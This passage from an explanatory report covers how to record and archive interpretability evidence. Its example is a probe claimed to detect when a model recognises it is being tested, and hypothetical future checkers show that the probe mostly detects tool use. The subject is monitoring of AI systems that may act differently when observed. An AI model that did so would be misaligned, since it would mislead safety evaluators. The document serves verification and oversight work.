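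The headline combines a measurement (900 transcripts score above 2.0) with an interpretation (a high score means the model recognised a test). The record should state them separately and give evidence for each, because the measurement can be correct even if the interpretation is wrong. It should also give the exact count, since "9%" could mean anything from 850 to 949 transcripts.

The weights entry has to record how the tested snapshot relates to the model customers use. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that compressed copies of a model often keep the original's name even though their weights differ. They also propose a lockfile for AI systems, which lists the exact version of every component tested together. In this record, the lockfile would contain the hashes of the weights, tokenizer, template, probe and code. A checker could then see at once if someone had combined the probe with snapshot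 19.

"Layer 40" is ambiguous too, because some programs number layers from 0 and others from 1, and some count the embedding step as a layer. A short piece of code that captures the right activations is clearer than a written description.

The tolerance is the distance between the new and saved activations, as a percentage of the saved vector's length. The developer should also measure this distance for some deliberately incorrect runs. Suppose snapshot 19 differs from the reference by 3%, and a copy of snapshot 17 compressed to 4 bits differs by 6%. A checker who finds a difference of 0.8% on a new chip can tell that rounding is a more likely cause than the wrong weights.

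A line or two is usually enough for each rejected analysis. Li and Li keep 11 "falsification cards", each with a hypothesis, the evidence against it and a verdict. One card corrects their own earlier conclusion. The developer could write a similar card for each probe or counting rule it dropped, and keep the scores so that others can judge the decision to drop it.

Software should fill in as many fields as possible while the experiment runs. Vonderhaar and colleagues used a library called yProv4ML for this, because common experiment trackers weren't built to record details such as preprocessing steps. People still have to write the interpretation and the reasons for rejecting an analysis. Auditors should list what they checked when they sign, because a signature adds little if the auditor never opened the file.

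### Which fields existing formats cover

Developers can use an existing format, Croissant, for most of this. It describes machine-learning datasets in a form that software can read. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs AI benchmarks, publishes it. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face already have Croissant descriptions. MLCommons (2026) announced that version 1.1 adds provenance records and usage policies that software can process.

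SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. Both now cover AI models. RO-Crate is a format for describing a folder of research files and the people and programs that produced them.

In the table, "yes" means a format has a specific place for most of a field, and "partly" means it covers some of the field or offers only a general description. Some entries are judgement calls.

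| Field | Croissant | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | RO-Crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, counting rule and threshold | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Weights | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tokenizer, template and prompts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Layer and capture point | No | No | No | No |
| Probe and training data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Code and environment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
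| Hardware and batch settings | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reference activations and tolerance | Partly | No | No | No |
| Analyses tried and rejected | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Signatories | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Access and retention | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

CycloneDX comes closest to providing the fields needed for the claim itself. Since version 1.6 it has had a section for recording claims with their evidence, counter-evidence and signatories, though this section is intended mainly for compliance with security standards. SPDX has fields for a metric and its decision threshold. RO-Crate can describe each run of a program with its inputs and outputs, including runs whose results the developer rejected.

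Croissant is the best fit for the transcripts and activations. This shortened example describes stored activations, leaving out the names of the files that contain them:

```
{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "tokens",
  "key": [{"@id": "tokens/transcript"}, {"@id": "tokens/position"}],
  "field": [
    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "tokens/transcript",
     "dataType": "sc:Text",
     "references": {"@id": "transcripts/id"}},
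    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "tokens/position",
     "dataType": "sc:Integer"},
    {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "tokens/activation",
     "dataType": "sc:Float", "isArray": true, "arrayShape": "7168",
     "description": "Output of layer 40, counting from 0"}
  ]
}
```

The transcript and position together identify each row, so software can match activations to tokens without relying on row order. Kozłowski's original analysis could not do this. But the layer appears only in the free-text description, where a program cannot reliably find it.

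MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) allows developers to add terms from other vocabularies, but software that reads the file must be programmed to interpret them. Interpretability researchers would therefore need to agree on terms for the layer, the capture point and the tolerance. Until they do, a developer could put these details in a small extra file and list that file in the record.

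A safety record should also be stricter about hashes than Croissant is. The Croissant specification strongly recommends hashes for versioned datasets but does not require them. Several of the "sha256" values in its examples are 32 characters long, while a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64. Software that accepts a record should check that every hash is present, has the right length and matches its file.

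A record that combines formats may contain separate descriptions that do not refer to one another. Cesarano and Monperrus criticize model cards and AI bills of materials for describing individual components without connecting them into a full chain. The developer could avoid this problem by using the same hash to identify the weights in every file.

### Three levels of archive

Not every claim justifies keeping everything. A developer could choose among three levels, each of which includes the material of the level before:

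| Level | What it contains | Approximate size | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and hashes | All the written fields, the hashes, and one score per transcript | 1 MB | Recount the result, try other thresholds, identify files |
| Runnable package | Weights, tokens, text, probe, code and reference activations | 2 TB | Recompute the scores and run new prompts |
| Package with stored activations | Layer-40 activations for every token | 3.4 TB | Apply new methods to the original activations, even if nobody can run the model |

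The metadata can usually be public. The scores are worth including with it because they take up little space and reveal almost nothing about the conversations. The developer or a custodian would hold the larger packages and let checkers work with them under supervision.

A reasonable rule would be to publish the metadata for every white-box claim and keep a runnable package for any claim that helped justify a release. Storing activations makes most sense if the developer might lose or delete the snapshot. It would add only about $170 over ten years at the lowest storage price quoted earlier.

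Kozłowski's release has a similar division. Anyone can check the totals and the code, a researcher with permission could check the patient-level data, and some material no longer exists at all. Kozłowski also sorts claims into four groups, which would suit a checker's report:

- retained, if the files establish the claim directly
- restricted, if a calculation holds only for the archived data
- unverifiable, if something necessary is missing
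- withdrawn, if the experiment did not measure what the claim describes

### A checker with only the metadata

In 2036, a checker downloads the metadata and counts 900 scores above 2.0, as reported. The count would be 1,400 with a threshold of 1.8 and 600 with a threshold of 2.2, so the percentage depends heavily on the threshold. The developer can justify 2.0 because only 1% of ordinary conversations score above it.

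The checker then asks for the weights. The developer supplies a file with the right name, but its hash does not match the one in the record. The file is a compressed copy the company had kept for a customer, and the original is gone. Without the recorded hash, the checker might have tested the copy and blamed any difference in results on the probe. The checker can confirm the count, but not that the model produced the scores, so the finding is unverifiable.

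### When the original hardware is gone

Now suppose the developer kept the runnable package, but nobody has a working H100. The package includes the software libraries but not the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine. The new chips need a newer driver that the old libraries don't support, so the checker has to rewrite part of the code.

The checker tests the rewritten code against the reference activations. On the first attempt, the results differ from the saved ones by 40%. The checker fixes a mistake in how the new code numbers token positions, and the difference falls to 0.8%, still outside the 0.5% tolerance but well below the 3% for snapshot 19.

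To find out whether rounding explains the remaining difference, the checker simulates the H100's arithmetic on an ordinary processor for five transcripts, using a tool like *Hawkeye* and the kernel names in the record. The difference drops below 0.5%. Simulating the H100 for all 10,000 transcripts would take too long, so the checker runs the others on the new chip.

The checker replays the archived tokens instead of generating new answers. Five transcripts fall below the threshold and two rise above it, leaving 897 above it. All seven had scored within 0.01 of the threshold in 2026. The result is still 9%, so the checker can classify the measurement as retained.

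The package also allows a replication, because the developer kept the model that played the user. The checker generates 10,000 new transcripts and finds that 9.4% exceed the threshold. If transcripts are independent, two samples of this size from the same setup would differ by no more than about 0.8 percentage points 95% of the time. The new result is within that range of the original, but it doesn't show that the probe detects test awareness.

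### When the probe read the wrong property

In another scenario for 2036, the developer has deleted snapshot 17 but kept the text and the stored activations. The checker reads the probe's training prompts and notices that the model had tools, such as file search, in every "test" prompt and in none of the "ordinary" ones. A probe trained on these prompts could have learned to detect tools instead of tests.

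Gulati and Wunder describe the same difficulty with their probe. They trained it on whether answers were correct, but a model's belief about an answer usually matches the truth. The probe might therefore detect the model's belief rather than correctness, and they can't tell which from their training data.

The checker sorts the scores by whether the model had tools:

| Conversations | Number | Above 2.0 | Share |
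|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with tools | 4,000 | 880 | 22% |
| Tests without tools | 6,000 | 20 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary use with tools | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Ordinary use without tools | 960 | 0 | 0% |

When conversations involve tools, the probe flags ordinary ones about as often as tests. Only 40 ordinary conversations involved tools, so their 25% flag rate is imprecise, and the checker looks for stronger evidence in the stored activations.

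All 10,000 audit transcripts are tests, so if the checker trains a new probe to separate transcripts with tools from those without, the probe cannot rely on any difference between tests and ordinary use. The new probe's direction is almost the same as the original's (cosine 0.97), which means the original probe had mostly been detecting tools.

The count of 900 is still correct, and all the hashes match, but the claim about test awareness has to be withdrawn. The checker can't replace it with a better percentage, because 40 ordinary conversations with tools are too few to train a reliable new probe. The result also doesn't show that the model was unaware of the tests. Investigating that would require running the same tasks with and without tools, both as tests and as ordinary requests, which the checker can't do without the weights.

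The developer could have run that experiment in 2026. A few hundred extra prompts would have been enough to vary the tools, length and format independently of whether the conversation was a test. Running them would have taken minutes, and storing their activations in the record would have taken little extra space.
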